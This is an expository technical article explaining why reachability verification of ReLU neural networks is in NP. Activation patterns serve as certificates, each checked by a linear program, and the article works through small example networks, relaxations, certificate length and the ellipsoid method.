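# Why ReLU Network Verification Is in NP: Activation Patterns as Certificates, Checked by Linear Programming

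## The verification question and what membership in NP requires

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to determine how a trained network behaves on every input in a given region, not only on the inputs tested. A typical question is whether any allowed input can make a network that advises pilots or reads road signs produce a forbidden output. For networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common kind of node, this question is in the complexity class NP. Problems in NP may be very hard to solve, but every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off, and the computer checks it by solving a linear program, a type of problem for which efficient algorithms exist.

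### Networks and activation patterns

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. The input layer holds n real numbers x₁, …, xₙ. Each node in a later layer computes z = w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ + b, where v₁, …, vₖ are the values of the previous layer, w₁, …, wₖ are the node's weights, and b is a constant called the bias. A ReLU node then outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. An identity node outputs z, and output layers usually consist of identity nodes. Values only flow forward, so a single pass from the first layer to the last determines every node value, and the network N computes a function from n real numbers to m real numbers.

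A small case from the lecture notes of Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, shows all of this at work. The network has two inputs, three ReLU nodes and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, −x₂), y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃.

The difference h₂ − h₃ always equals x₂, so y is x₂ plus the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂. The network therefore computes the larger of its two inputs.

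The activation pattern of an input has one bit per ReLU node: 1 if the node is on and outputs z, 0 if it is off and outputs 0. Three inputs to the small network give three different patterns:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | z at the three ReLU nodes | Node outputs | Activation pattern | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 1, 2, −2 | 1, 2, 0 | 1 1 0 | 3 |
| (1, 4) | −3, 4, −4 | 0, 4, 0 | 0 1 0 | 4 |
| (−1, −2) | 1, −2, 2 | 1, 0, 2 | 1 0 1 | −1 |

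If z is exactly 0, either bit describes the node correctly, because "outputs z" and "outputs 0" then mean the same thing. The network is linear across inputs that share a pattern. For example, y = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁ wherever the pattern is 1 1 0, and y = x₂ wherever it is 0 1 0. The function bends only where a node switches on or off.

### REACH and the safety question

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, state the decision problem in its standard form and call it REACH. An instance consists of a network N, an input specification and an output specification. Each specification is a conjunction of linear inequalities with rational coefficients. REACH asks whether some input x in ℝⁿ satisfies the input specification while N(x) satisfies the output specification.

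Sälzer and Lange speak of "valid" inputs and outputs, which can mislead readers with a safety background. To look for dangerous behaviour, one writes the *forbidden* outputs into the output specification. A violation is then an allowed input that produces a forbidden output, and REACH is the problem of deciding whether one exists. The safety question is the complement of REACH, because every allowed input avoids the forbidden outputs exactly when no violation exists.

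Local robustness motivates much of this work. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the solver of that name for ReLU networks, calls a network δ-locally robust at a point x̄ if it assigns the same label to x̄ and to every x with ‖x − x̄‖∞ ≤ δ. The maximum norm ‖x − x̄‖∞ is the largest absolute difference in any one coordinate, so the neighbourhood is a box described completely by the 2n inequalities x̄ᵢ − δ ≤ xᵢ ≤ x̄ᵢ + δ. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) observes that certifying robustness is a reachability question, with the wrong decisions as the target region.

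Katz and colleagues tried this on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right", and recommends the one with the lowest score. Suppose it recommends "clear of conflict" at x̄, with score y₁. A violation is an input in the box at which some other advisory j has a score yⱼ ≤ y₁. Each of the other four advisories gives one REACH instance, and if the answer to all four is no, the network is robust at x̄. Ties count as violations here because the specifications allow ≤ but not <; strict inequalities need a little extra work. At one of their test points, the solver found violations for δ = 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and proved that none exist for δ = 0.025 and 0.01.

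### Certificates and checkers

A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, each called an instance. P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed polynomial in the length L of the instance, such as 5L³.

To be in NP, a problem needs only a polynomial-time checker, a procedure that reads an instance together with an additional string called the certificate. For every yes-instance, the checker must accept at least one certificate of polynomial length, and for every no-instance it must reject every string. One example is the question of whether some of the numbers −9, −4, 1, 3, 6, 11 add up to zero. Finding such a selection may require trying many combinations, but anyone given the certificate "−4, 1, 3" can confirm the yes answer with two additions.

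The class coNP is defined like NP, but with short certificates for no answers instead of yes answers. Every problem in P is in both classes, since a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the instance itself. Whether P equals NP and whether NP equals coNP are open problems, though most computer scientists expect that neither equality holds.

Research papers often describe membership in NP as "guess and verify", where an imaginary machine guesses the certificate and then runs the checker. This is shorthand for "there exists a certificate that the checker accepts", and does not describe how a real program works.

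A proof that REACH is in NP thus has three duties, apart from naming a checker that runs in polynomial time:

- Every yes-instance must have a certificate that the checker accepts.
- The length of this certificate must be polynomial in the bit length of the instance.
- No no-instance may have an accepted certificate.

The obvious certificate is an input that violates the property, which is what Katz and colleagues proposed in 2017. It can be checked by running it through the network and comparing the result with the specifications. This certificate easily meets the first and third requirements, but it may not meet the requirement on length. REACH lets the inputs range over all real numbers. A real number may have no finite notation, and a rational one may need far more digits than the instance has. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that the 2017 proof does not rule this out. The gap can be closed,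 but a certificate made of on/off bits avoids it.

### Bit length and linear programs

"Short" needs a unit. The bit length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down, with each rational number as a pair of binary integers, numerator and denominator. Bollig gives an explicit formula for a fraction p/q in lowest terms:

1 + ⌈log₂(|p| + 1) + 1⌉ + ⌈log₂(q + 1) + 1⌉.

By this count, the weight 0.33, or 33/100, has length 16, and the integer 1,000,000 has length 24. Length depends on the number of digits rather than the magnitude, so an algorithm that takes a million steps because the instance contains the number 1,000,000 is not polynomial in this sense. The length of a matrix is the sum of the lengths of its entries, including zeros. The bit length of a REACH instance is the total length of all weights, all biases and all constants in the two specifications.

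For the network that computes the maximum, the weights and biases come to 59 bits. Its activation pattern has 3.

This is also why the weights have to be rational. An instance must be a finite string, and not every real number can be encoded in one. The conference version of the argument, Sälzer and Lange (2021), *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, defined weights as real constants, and the 2022 journal version changed them to rational ones. The restriction doesn't exclude trained networks, because their weights are stored as floating-point numbers, which are rational.

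The remaining tool is the linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities over real variables, sometimes with a linear expression to maximise or minimise. Without such an expression, the problem is just to decide whether a solution exists. The system x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 has a solution, for instance (1, 1), but it has none if the 3 is replaced with a 1. Algorithms exist that decide every such system in time polynomial in its bit length, however many variables it has.

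Most of a REACH instance already has the form of a linear program. The two specifications are linear inequalities, and the weighted sum at each node is a linear equation. As Katz and colleagues note, only the ReLU nodes do not fit. All constraints of a linear program must hold together, whereas a ReLU node allows two alternatives: either z ≥ 0 and the output is z, or z ≤ 0 and the output is 0. One bit per node specifies which case applies, so the remaining constraints are all linear.

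### Which question is in NP

The certificate shows that a violation exists, so REACH is in NP. The safety question is in coNP, because the answer "no, this network is not safe" has a short certificate. Solvers also look for a violation, so in the experiments of Katz and colleagues, SAT (satisfiable) means that the solver has found a violating input, and UNSAT means that the property holds.

The literature is often careless about which verification problem is NP-complete, that is, among the hardest problems in NP. Katz and colleagues write in their introduction that verifying even simple properties of networks is NP-complete, but the more precise claim in their appendix concerns satisfiability, meaning whether a suitable input exists. Later papers repeat the looser claim. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*,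 define verification as deciding whether a property holds for *all* inputs in a region, and describe the search for a counterexample as its dual. A few paragraphs later they report that "robustness verification" of ReLU networks is NP-complete, without saying which of the two problems they mean. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) likewise asks whether a safety property holds and then classes the procedures that decide it as NP-complete. Bollig distinguishes the two, stating that the existential questions are NP-complete and the universal ones coNP-complete.

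The slip hardly matters for running times, because an algorithm that decides REACH also decides the safety question if its answer is reversed. It matters much more for certificates. If the safety question were in NP, every safe network would have a short, quickly checkable proof of its safety. Because the question is coNP-complete, NP and coNP would then be equal, which nobody has proved and few expect. A developer who finds a violation can therefore always provide compact evidence of it, but one whose network is safe may have no comparably compact proof.

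### An upper bound, not an algorithm

Membership in NP limits how hard a problem can be. Proving that REACH is among the hardest problems in NP takes a separate argument, since NP also contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. Membership does not make REACH easy either, because the definition requires every yes-instance to have a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time, but does not require a fast way to find it. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes, which allows 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Checking one pattern is routine, but checking them all is infeasible, so every practical solver tries to check far fewer.

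The upper bound is still useful because it implies that even a brute-force search terminates with the correct answer. This is not obvious, since a box contains infinitely many inputs. But there are only finitely many activation patterns, and one linear program checks all the inputs that share a pattern.

The argument for membership in NP is short enough that verification papers have been proving the result again and again for a decade, as Wurm (2026) remarks in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. In Sälzer and Lange's 2021 version, the certificate uses one bit per ReLU node to state whether the node is on or off. With these bits fixed, the network, the conditions that make each bit correct and the two specifications form one linear program, which the checker solves in polynomial time. Any violation gives a solution to the linear program for its activation pattern,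 and any solution of such a program contains a violation, so the checker accepts some certificate exactly when a violation exists.

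## Turning an activation pattern into a linear program

Sälzer and Lange (2021) build the linear program for an activation pattern in two steps. They first rewrite the whole instance as a list of constraints, without using the certificate. Then they use the certificate's bits to replace each constraint that contains a ReLU with linear ones.

### From the network to constraints

The list has one real variable for each input and one for each node. In each node's weighted sum z, the values v₁, …, vₖ are now the variables of the previous layer. An identity node with variable y contributes the equation y = z, and a ReLU node with variable h contributes h = ReLU(z). The list also includes the two specifications, unchanged.

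Sälzer and Lange call such a list a ReLU-linear program. A solution assigns each variable a real value so that all constraints hold.

With a variable for every node, each constraint contains the weights and bias of a single node, exactly as they appear in the instance, and the list of constraints is hardly longer than the instance. Substituting each layer into the next until only the inputs are left would also work, but it would require multiplying weights together.

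### Fixing the bits

The checker then uses the bits to choose the constraints for each node:

| Node | Constraints |
|---|---|
| ReLU node with bit 1 | z ≥ 0 and h = z |
| ReLU node with bit 0 | z ≤ 0 and h = 0 |
| Identity node | y = z |

For an activation pattern a, let LP(a) be the linear program made of these constraints and the two specifications. It has no objective.

Each ReLU node contributes an equation and an inequality. The equations make the network linear, since a node with bit 1 behaves like an identity node and a node with bit 0 always outputs 0. Bollig observes that reachability for networks with only identity nodes is just linear programming, and the equations reduce a ReLU network to nearly that case. The inequalities, or sign conditions, restrict the linear network to the inputs on which it agrees with the original ReLU network.

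### A network with three ReLU nodes

Consider a network with two inputs, both between 0 and 1, and the following nodes:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1/2)
y = h₃ − h₁

An output y is forbidden if y ≥ 1/4. The nodes h₁ and h₂ form the first hidden layer, and h₃ is in the second. In a strictly layered network, an identity node next to h₃ would carry h₁ forward to the output. Its variable would always equal h₁, so we omit it.

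For the pattern 1 1 1, the linear program is:

- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and h₁ = x₁ − x₂
- x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0 and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1
- h₁ + h₂ − 1/2 ≥ 0 and h₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 1/2
- y = h₃ − h₁
- y ≥ 1/4

This program has six variables and twelve constraints. A computer would hand it to a linear programming algorithm as it stands, but it is small enough to solve by substitution. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 2x₁ − 1, so h₃ = 2x₁ − 3/2 and y = x₁ + x₂ − 3/2. The condition y ≥ 1/4 therefore becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 7/4. Combined with x₁ ≥ x₂, this forces x₁ to be at least 7/8, and the sign conditions for h₂ and h₃ then hold automatically. Inside the square of allowed inputs, only two conditions are left:

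x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 7/4.

The input (1, 3/4) satisfies both. Running it through the original network, with no reference to the pattern, gives the same values as the linear program:

| Node | z | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1/4 |
| h₂ | 1 + 3/4 − 1 = 3/4 | 3/4 |
| h₃ | 1/4 + 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| y | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 | 1/4 |

The output is exactly 1/4, so (1, 3/4) is a violation.

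### Why the checker is right

The claim to prove is that a REACH instance has a violation exactly when LP(a) has a solution for at least one pattern a.

**From a solution to a violation.** Suppose that LP(a) has a solution, and let x be the part of it that belongs to the input variables. The other variables then hold exactly the values that the network computes on x. To see this, go through the network layer by layer. The input variables are correct by definition. If the variables of one layer are correct, then z is the true weighted sum for every node in the next layer, which leaves three cases:

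- For a ReLU node with bit 1, the constraints say z ≥ 0 and h = z. Since z is not negative, z = max(0, z), so h is the correct output.
- For a ReLU node with bit 0, the constraints say z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Since z is not positive, max(0, z) = 0, so h is again correct.
- For an identity node, the constraint y = z is the definition of its output.

Repeating the argument through the last layer gives output variables equal to N(x). The linear program includes both specifications, so x satisfies the input specification and N(x) satisfies the output specification, which makes x a violation.

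The bits do not need to come from a real input. Even if someone chose them at random or to deceive the checker, any solution to the linear program would still contain a true violation. If the bits match no violating input, the linear program has no solution and the checker rejects them. A no-instance therefore has no accepted certificate, as membership in NP requires.

Without the sign conditions, the linear program can have false solutions. Suppose we keep the equations for the pattern 1 0 0 in the three-node network, h₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 0, but drop the inequalities. The input (0, 1) would then give h₁ = −1 and y = 1, which looks like a violation. In the real network, h₁ and y are both 0 at this input. The condition x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 excludes the false solution.

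Suppose that x is a violation. Running the network on x gives every node a value. Let each ReLU node's bit be 1 if its z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The node values then solve the linear program for this pattern. A node with bit 1 has z ≥ 0 and outputs z, while a node with bit 0 has z < 0 and outputs 0, so both satisfy their constraints. The identity nodes satisfy their equations, and the specifications hold because x is a violation. Every yes-instance therefore has a certificate that the checker accepts. For example, the input (1, 3/4) gives z the values 1/4, 3/4 and 1/2 at the three ReLU nodes, so the pattern is 1 1 1.

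The recipe also works for irrational violations. The input (1, √3/2) violates the property because its coordinates add up to about 1.87, and its activation pattern is still 1 1 1. The proof avoids the difficulty with the 2017 certificate because it only needs the solution to exist.

A pattern that does not fit one violation may fit another. For example, the bits 0 1 1 do not fit (1, 3/4), because x₁ − x₂ is positive there, but they fit another violation and so are an equally good certificate.

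### All eight patterns

Three ReLU nodes allow eight activation patterns, and the linear programs for two of these patterns have a solution. The cases are easy to sort using the third node.

If the third node is off, then h₃ = 0 and y = −h₁. A ReLU's output is never negative, so y is at most 0 and can't reach 1/4. This rules out the patterns 1 1 0, 1 0 0, 0 1 0 and 0 0 0.

If the third node is on, then y = (h₁ + h₂ − 1/2) − h₁ = h₂ − 1/2, so the output depends only on the second node. When that node is off, y = −1/2, which rules out the patterns 1 0 1 and 0 0 1. When it is on, y = x₁ + x₂ − 3/2, and the output is forbidden if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 7/4. This can happen with the first node on or off. For the pattern 0 1 1, the remaining conditions are x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 7/4. One solution is (3/4, 1), which gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 3/4, h₃ = 1/4 and y = 1/4.

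| Pattern | Allowed inputs that fit the pattern | y on these inputs | Does LP(a) have a solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ ≥ 3/4 | x₁ + x₂ − 3/2 | Yes, e.g. (1, 3/4) |
| 0 1 1 | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3/2 | x₁ + x₂ − 3/2 | Yes, e.g. (3/4, 1) |
| 1 0 1 | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1/2, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | −1/2 | No, y is too small |
| 0 0 1 | none | – | No, the bits contradict each other |
| 1 1 0 | x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ ≤ 3/4 | x₂ − x₁ | No, y is at most 0 |
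| 1 0 0 | 0 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1/2, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₂ − x₁ | No, y is at most 0 |
| 0 1 0 | x₁ ≤ x₂, 1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3/2 | 0 | No, y is 0 |
| 0 0 0 | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | No, y is 0 |

No input produces the pattern 0 0 1, regardless of the output specification, because when the first two nodes are off, the third has z = 0 + 0 − 1/2 = −1/2 and cannot be on. The other five failing patterns do occur, but only at inputs with permitted outputs. The linear program has no solution in either case, so the checker doesn't need to distinguish between them.

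### Ties

At the input (7/8, 7/8), the first node has z = 7/8 − 7/8 = 0. The other values are h₂ = 3/4, h₃ = 1/4 and y = 1/4, so this is another violation. A bit of 1 requires z ≥ 0 and h₁ = z, and a bit of 0 requires z ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0. When z = 0, both pairs of constraints hold with h₁ = 0, so the point satisfies the linear programs for both 1 1 1 and 0 1 1.

More generally, changing the bit of a tied node changes neither its output nor anything in later layers. If k nodes have z = 0 at some input, the same node values fit exactly 2ᵏ patterns. For example, the first and third nodes are tied at (3/4, 3/4), so the patterns 1 1 1, 0 1 1, 1 1 0 and 0 1 0 all fit. This input is harmless, since its output is 0. The overlap does not affect the proof, because a yes-instance may have several accepted certificates.

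Authors disagree about what to call a tied node (z = 0). Sälzer and Lange define it as inactive in their 2021 paper, although their proof gives it bit 1, and they count it as active in the 2022 version. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) calls a node active only if z > 0. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) gives each node one of three symbols, −1, 0 or 1, where 0 marks inputs that lie on the node's boundary.

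Such conventions matter when every input must have exactly one pattern. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses patterns this way, so the sets of inputs with different patterns never overlap and together fill the input space. As a result, these sets can be open, closed or neither. If ties count as off, the set for 0 1 1 in the example is defined by x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 3/2, so it includes its boundary on one side but not the other.

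Letting the patterns overlap at z = 0 is better for the checker, because an ordinary linear program does not allow strict inequalities such as z > 0. Bollig writes the on case as z > 0 when he translates networks into logic, which allows strict inequalities. Replacing z > 0 with z ≥ 0 adds only the case z = 0 and h = 0, which is correct because the two pieces of ReLU meet at 0. An activation function that jumps from one value to another would need more care, as would a specification with a strict inequality.

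### The geometry of a pattern

Each sign condition is a linear inequality in the previous layer's variables. Once the bits are fixed, those variables are affine functions of the input (linear functions plus a constant), so each sign condition becomes a linear inequality in the input. The inputs that fit a pattern form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and the network is affine on it.

Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, show how to compute the polyhedron and the affine function in a single pass through the network. (Their "certificates" are guaranteed distances to the nearest misclassified input, not certificates in the sense of NP.) Suppose the weighted sums of some layer are Cx + d, with a matrix C and a vector d. Let D be the diagonal matrix with the layer's bits on its diagonal, so that multiplying by D keeps the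 rows of the nodes that are on and sets the others to zero. If the next layer has weights W and biases b, its weighted sums are

W D (Cx + d) + b = (W D C) x + (W D d + b),

which again has the form of a matrix times x plus a vector. The process can therefore continue to the output. Along the way, each row of Cx + d gives one inequality, with its sign reversed if the bit is 0. The polyhedron has as many inequalities as the network has ReLU nodes, apart from those of the input specification.

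In the example with pattern 0 1 1, the first layer has the weighted sums x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1. The first node is inactive, so we reverse the sign of its sum to get x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0. The second node is active, which gives x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0. The matrix D removes x₁ − x₂, so the third node's only input is x₁ + x₂ − 1, and its weighted sum is x₁ + x₂ − 3/2. This node is also active, so x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3/2. That inequality implies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which leaves the two conditions in the table.

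The seven patterns that occur divide the square of allowed inputs into four triangles and three quadrilaterals. Along each line between these regions, some node has z = 0. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes such boundaries in the larger space that has a coordinate for each node as well as each input. Each pattern defines a polyhedron in that space, and two patterns' polyhedra meet exactly where every node whose bits differ has z = 0 and h = 0. The patterns 1 1 1 and 0 1 1 differ only in the first bit, so the solutions their programs share lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, between (7/8, 7/8) and (1, 1).

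Moving from the larger space to the inputs loses no information, because the equations determine every node value once x is known. Gokavarapu proves that the union of all these polyhedra is exactly the set of runs of the network. This is the correctness proof in geometric form, before the input and output specifications restrict the polyhedra to violations.

Singla and Feizi point out that a network may remain linear across several neighbouring patterns. In the example, y = x₁ + x₂ − 3/2 for both 1 1 1 and 0 1 1, so the violations form one triangle with corners (3/4, 1), (1, 3/4) and (1, 1), which the diagonal divides between the two patterns. Either half is enough to show that the network is unsafe.

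For other networks, the inputs that violate the property may form separate regions. The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. If outputs of at least 1 are forbidden, the violations are x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1. No single linear program can have exactly these inputs in its solutions, because the solutions of a linear program form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. The violations under any one activation pattern do form a convex set, and the certificate specifies which pattern to check.

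### Exact programs and relaxations

Network verification software also solves linear programs, called relaxations, that cover many activation patterns at once. Their feasible sets include the node values from every run of the network, but because these sets must be convex, they also include combinations of values that the network never produces.

The standard relaxation of a single ReLU node needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u for z. If l is negative and u is positive, the node could be on or off. Its graph then consists of two line segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is a triangle, which Gokavarapu describes with the inequalities

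l ≤ z ≤ u, h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities contain no activation bits, so verifiers can substitute them for h = ReLU(z) at every node and solve one linear program for the whole network.

In the three-node example, z ranges from −1 to 1 at both nodes of the first layer. Their outputs lie between 0 and 1, so simple addition bounds z at the third node between −1/2 and 3/2. At the input (1/2, 1/2), the real network has z = 0 at the first two nodes, so h₁ = h₂ = h₃ = 0 and y = 0. The relaxation allows h₂ to be as large as (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. With h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1/2, the third node has z = 0, and its output can be as large as (3/4)(0 + 1/2) = 3/8. The relaxation therefore allows y = 3/8, which is above the threshold of 1/4, although the true output is 0.

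A solution of the relaxation thus does not prove a violation, whereas a solution of LP(a) always does. If the relaxation has no solution, then no pattern has one and the network is safe, but if LP(a) has no solution, only the pattern a is ruled out. Verifiers also use relaxations to bound the output. In the relaxed example, the largest y is 3/4, at (1, 1), while the true maximum is 1/2, at the same input. The relaxed maximum is never below the true one, so it would prove safety if it fell below the threshold.

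The exact program and the relaxation are closely related. A common way to encode a ReLU node for optimisation software, known as the big-M encoding, adds a variable δ to h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, together with

h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

For δ = 1, these constraints force h = z with z ≥ 0, and for δ = 0 they force h = 0 with z ≤ 0. Apart from the bounds on z, these are the constraints in LP(a), with δ as the bit. Gokavarapu also proves that if δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the possible pairs (z, h) are exactly those in the triangle. The false solution at (1/2, 1/2) corresponds to the "bits" 0, 1/2 and 1/4.

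Sälzer and Lange note in the 2022 version that the big-M encoding needs finite bounds on z at every node, which in general exist only if the input specification bounds every input. LP(a) needs no such bounds, so the proof of NP membership that uses it also covers instances in which an input can be arbitrarily large.

Verifiers move from relaxations towards exact programs by splitting nodes into their on and off cases. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that in the worst case the splitting covers every combination of cases, leaving only simple linear programs. *E-Globe* (2026) can reach such a program without splitting every node. Its solver proposes an input and values for the ReLU nodes, and the verifier reads an activation pattern from these values. With this pattern fixed, finding the worst output is a linear program whose result is exact for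 all inputs that fit the pattern.

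## The length of the certificate and the cost of checking it

The correctness proof shows that an instance has an accepted activation pattern exactly when it is a yes-instance. Membership in NP also requires the pattern to be short and the checker to build and solve LP(a) in polynomial time.

### One bit per ReLU node

A certificate for a network with s ReLU nodes is exactly s bits long, which is always shorter than the instance. Each ReLU node has a bias and at least one incoming weight. In Bollig's encoding even the number 0 takes 4 bits, so the instance contains at least 8 bits for every bit of the certificate.

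The certificate is usually much smaller than the network's description. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU nodes each, and 5 outputs. Its 13,000 weights and 305 biases take 425,760 bits at 32 bits per number, while the certificate takes 300 bits.

The certificate's length does not depend on the number of inputs. A classifier that reads a million pixel values but has only 300 ReLU nodes also needs 300 bits, whereas a certificate that lists the pixels needs a million numbers. The bits specify only which ReLU nodes are active, so the checker must still determine whether suitable real inputs exist. Sälzer and Lange remark that guessing is needed because of the ReLU nodes, not the input values, and conclude that REACH is in P for networks with a bounded number of ReLU nodes. With ten ReLU nodes, for example, an algorithm can solve the linear programs for all 1,024 patterns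 and needs no certificate.

### The size of the linear program

Suppose that a network has n inputs, s ReLU nodes and m identity nodes, and that the two specifications contain c inequalities. Each ReLU node contributes an equation and a sign condition, so LP(a) has

n + s + m variables and 2s + m + c constraints.

For the three-node example, this gives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 variables and 6 + 1 + 5 = 12 constraints, as before. For a robustness question about an ACAS Xu network, the box around the input gives 10 inequalities and the comparison of two advisories gives one more, so the program has 310 variables and 616 constraints.

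The program's size also depends on the numbers in it, but these are only the unchanged weights and biases and a 1 or −1 for each node's own variable. A weight that leads into a node with bit 1 appears twice, in h = z and in z ≥ 0. The checker can avoid this duplication by writing h ≥ 0 instead of z ≥ 0, which is equivalent when h = z. It can therefore write the whole program in one pass through the instance.

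Sälzer and Lange describe the program's size as linear in the size of the instance. This is right if the program lists only the nonzero coefficients and we ignore the few bits needed to identify the variable each one belongs to. As a full matrix, the ACAS Xu program has 616 × 310 = 190,960 entries, of which at most 13,617 are nonzero. Writing out all the zeros makes the size quadratic at worst, which is still polynomial.

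### Substituting the hidden nodes away

The checker could instead express every node in terms of the inputs, using the matrix products from the previous section. The ACAS Xu program would then have 5 variables and 311 constraints (300 sign conditions and the 11 inequalities of the specifications), but its coefficients would be longer.

To see how much longer, take integer weights with absolute values below 2ᵇ and layers of width w. An entry in the product of two weight matrices is a sum of w terms, each of which is a product of two weights. Its absolute value is below w · 2²ᵇ, so it needs at most 2b + log₂ w bits, rounded up and without the sign. Every further matrix adds another b + log₂ w. The entries in a product of k matrices therefore need at most

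kb + (k − 1) log₂ w bits.

The activation pattern only replaces some rows with zeros, so it cannot raise the entries above this bound. The constants, which collect the biases, need at most one more bit if the biases are also below 2ᵇ.

For six matrices, width 50 and 8-bit weights, the bound is 48 + 5 × 5.64 ≈ 76.2, which rounds up to 77 bits. A network whose weights are all 255 reaches it, because each entry of the product is then 255⁶ × 50⁵, or about 8.6 × 10²², which has 77 binary digits. The length of the entries grows only linearly with depth, although their values grow exponentially, so the substituted program also has polynomial size.

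A short calculation can produce a very long number. Squaring 3 thirty times takes thirty multiplications, yet the result has about 1.7 billion binary digits, because each squaring doubles the length. Numbers in a ReLU network cannot grow this way, because the network multiplies node values only by weights, never by each other, and the weights of each layer enter the product once.

Fractions require a little more work because their denominators may differ. For example, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 = 247/210. In Bollig's encoding, the sum takes 19 bits, which is more than any single term but less than the 26 bits the four terms take together.

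The same way of counting bits works for whole layers. Let Q be the product of all denominators in a layer's weight matrix. Multiplying the matrix by Q makes every entry an integer, and none has more bits than the layer's weights occupy in the instance. The checker can multiply the integer matrices and divide the result by the product of the Qs. Numerators and denominators then have at most about as many bits as the whole instance, plus log₂ w for each layer.

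LP(a) needs no such calculation because it never combines the weights of different nodes. If an algorithm requires integer coefficients, the checker can scale each constraint separately. For instance, multiplying x₁/2 + x₂/3 ≤ 1/5 by 30 gives 15x₁ + 10x₂ ≤ 6, which has the same solutions. Each scaled coefficient is at most about as long as the original constraint, so the size of the linear program remains polynomial.

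### Why linear programming is in P

The first polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming were Khachiyan's ellipsoid method (1979) and Karmarkar's interior-point methods (1984), according to *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026).

The ellipsoid method starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that is large enough to contain a solution if there is one. It checks whether the centre satisfies every constraint. If so, the centre is a solution. Otherwise the method picks a constraint that the centre violates and cuts the ellipsoid in half, parallel to the boundary of that constraint. Only one half can contain solutions, so the method encloses that half in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats the check.

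For the pattern 1 1 1 in the three-node example, substitution left the conditions x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 7/4 inside the unit square. Starting with the circle through the corners of the square, the method tests five centres:

| Test | Centre | x₁ + x₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1.00 | Too small |
| 2 | (2/3, 2/3) | 1.33 | Too small |
| 3 | (7/9, 7/9) | 1.56 | Too small |
| 4 | (23/27, 23/27) | 1.70 | Too small |
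| 5 | (73/81, 73/81) | 1.80 | Solution |

Each new ellipse has 77% of the area of the one before. The network's output at the last centre is 49/162, or about 0.30, so this input is a violation.

With N variables, each step multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(N+1))), so halving the volume takes at most a number of steps proportional to N + 1. For 310 variables, it takes at most 432 steps. The number of halvings depends on the bit length of the linear program. Longer numbers can describe solutions that are further away, so the first ellipsoid has to be larger. They can also describe smaller solution sets, so the ellipsoid has to shrink further before the method can conclude that there is no solution. Each effect changes the volume by a factor that is at most exponential in a polynomial of the bit length, so a polynomial number of halvings is enough.

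The constraints 2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≤ x ≤ 2⁻⁹⁹ on a single variable x take about 200 bits to write down. Repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 reaches a solution at the 99th midpoint, so the number of steps is roughly proportional to the number of bits.

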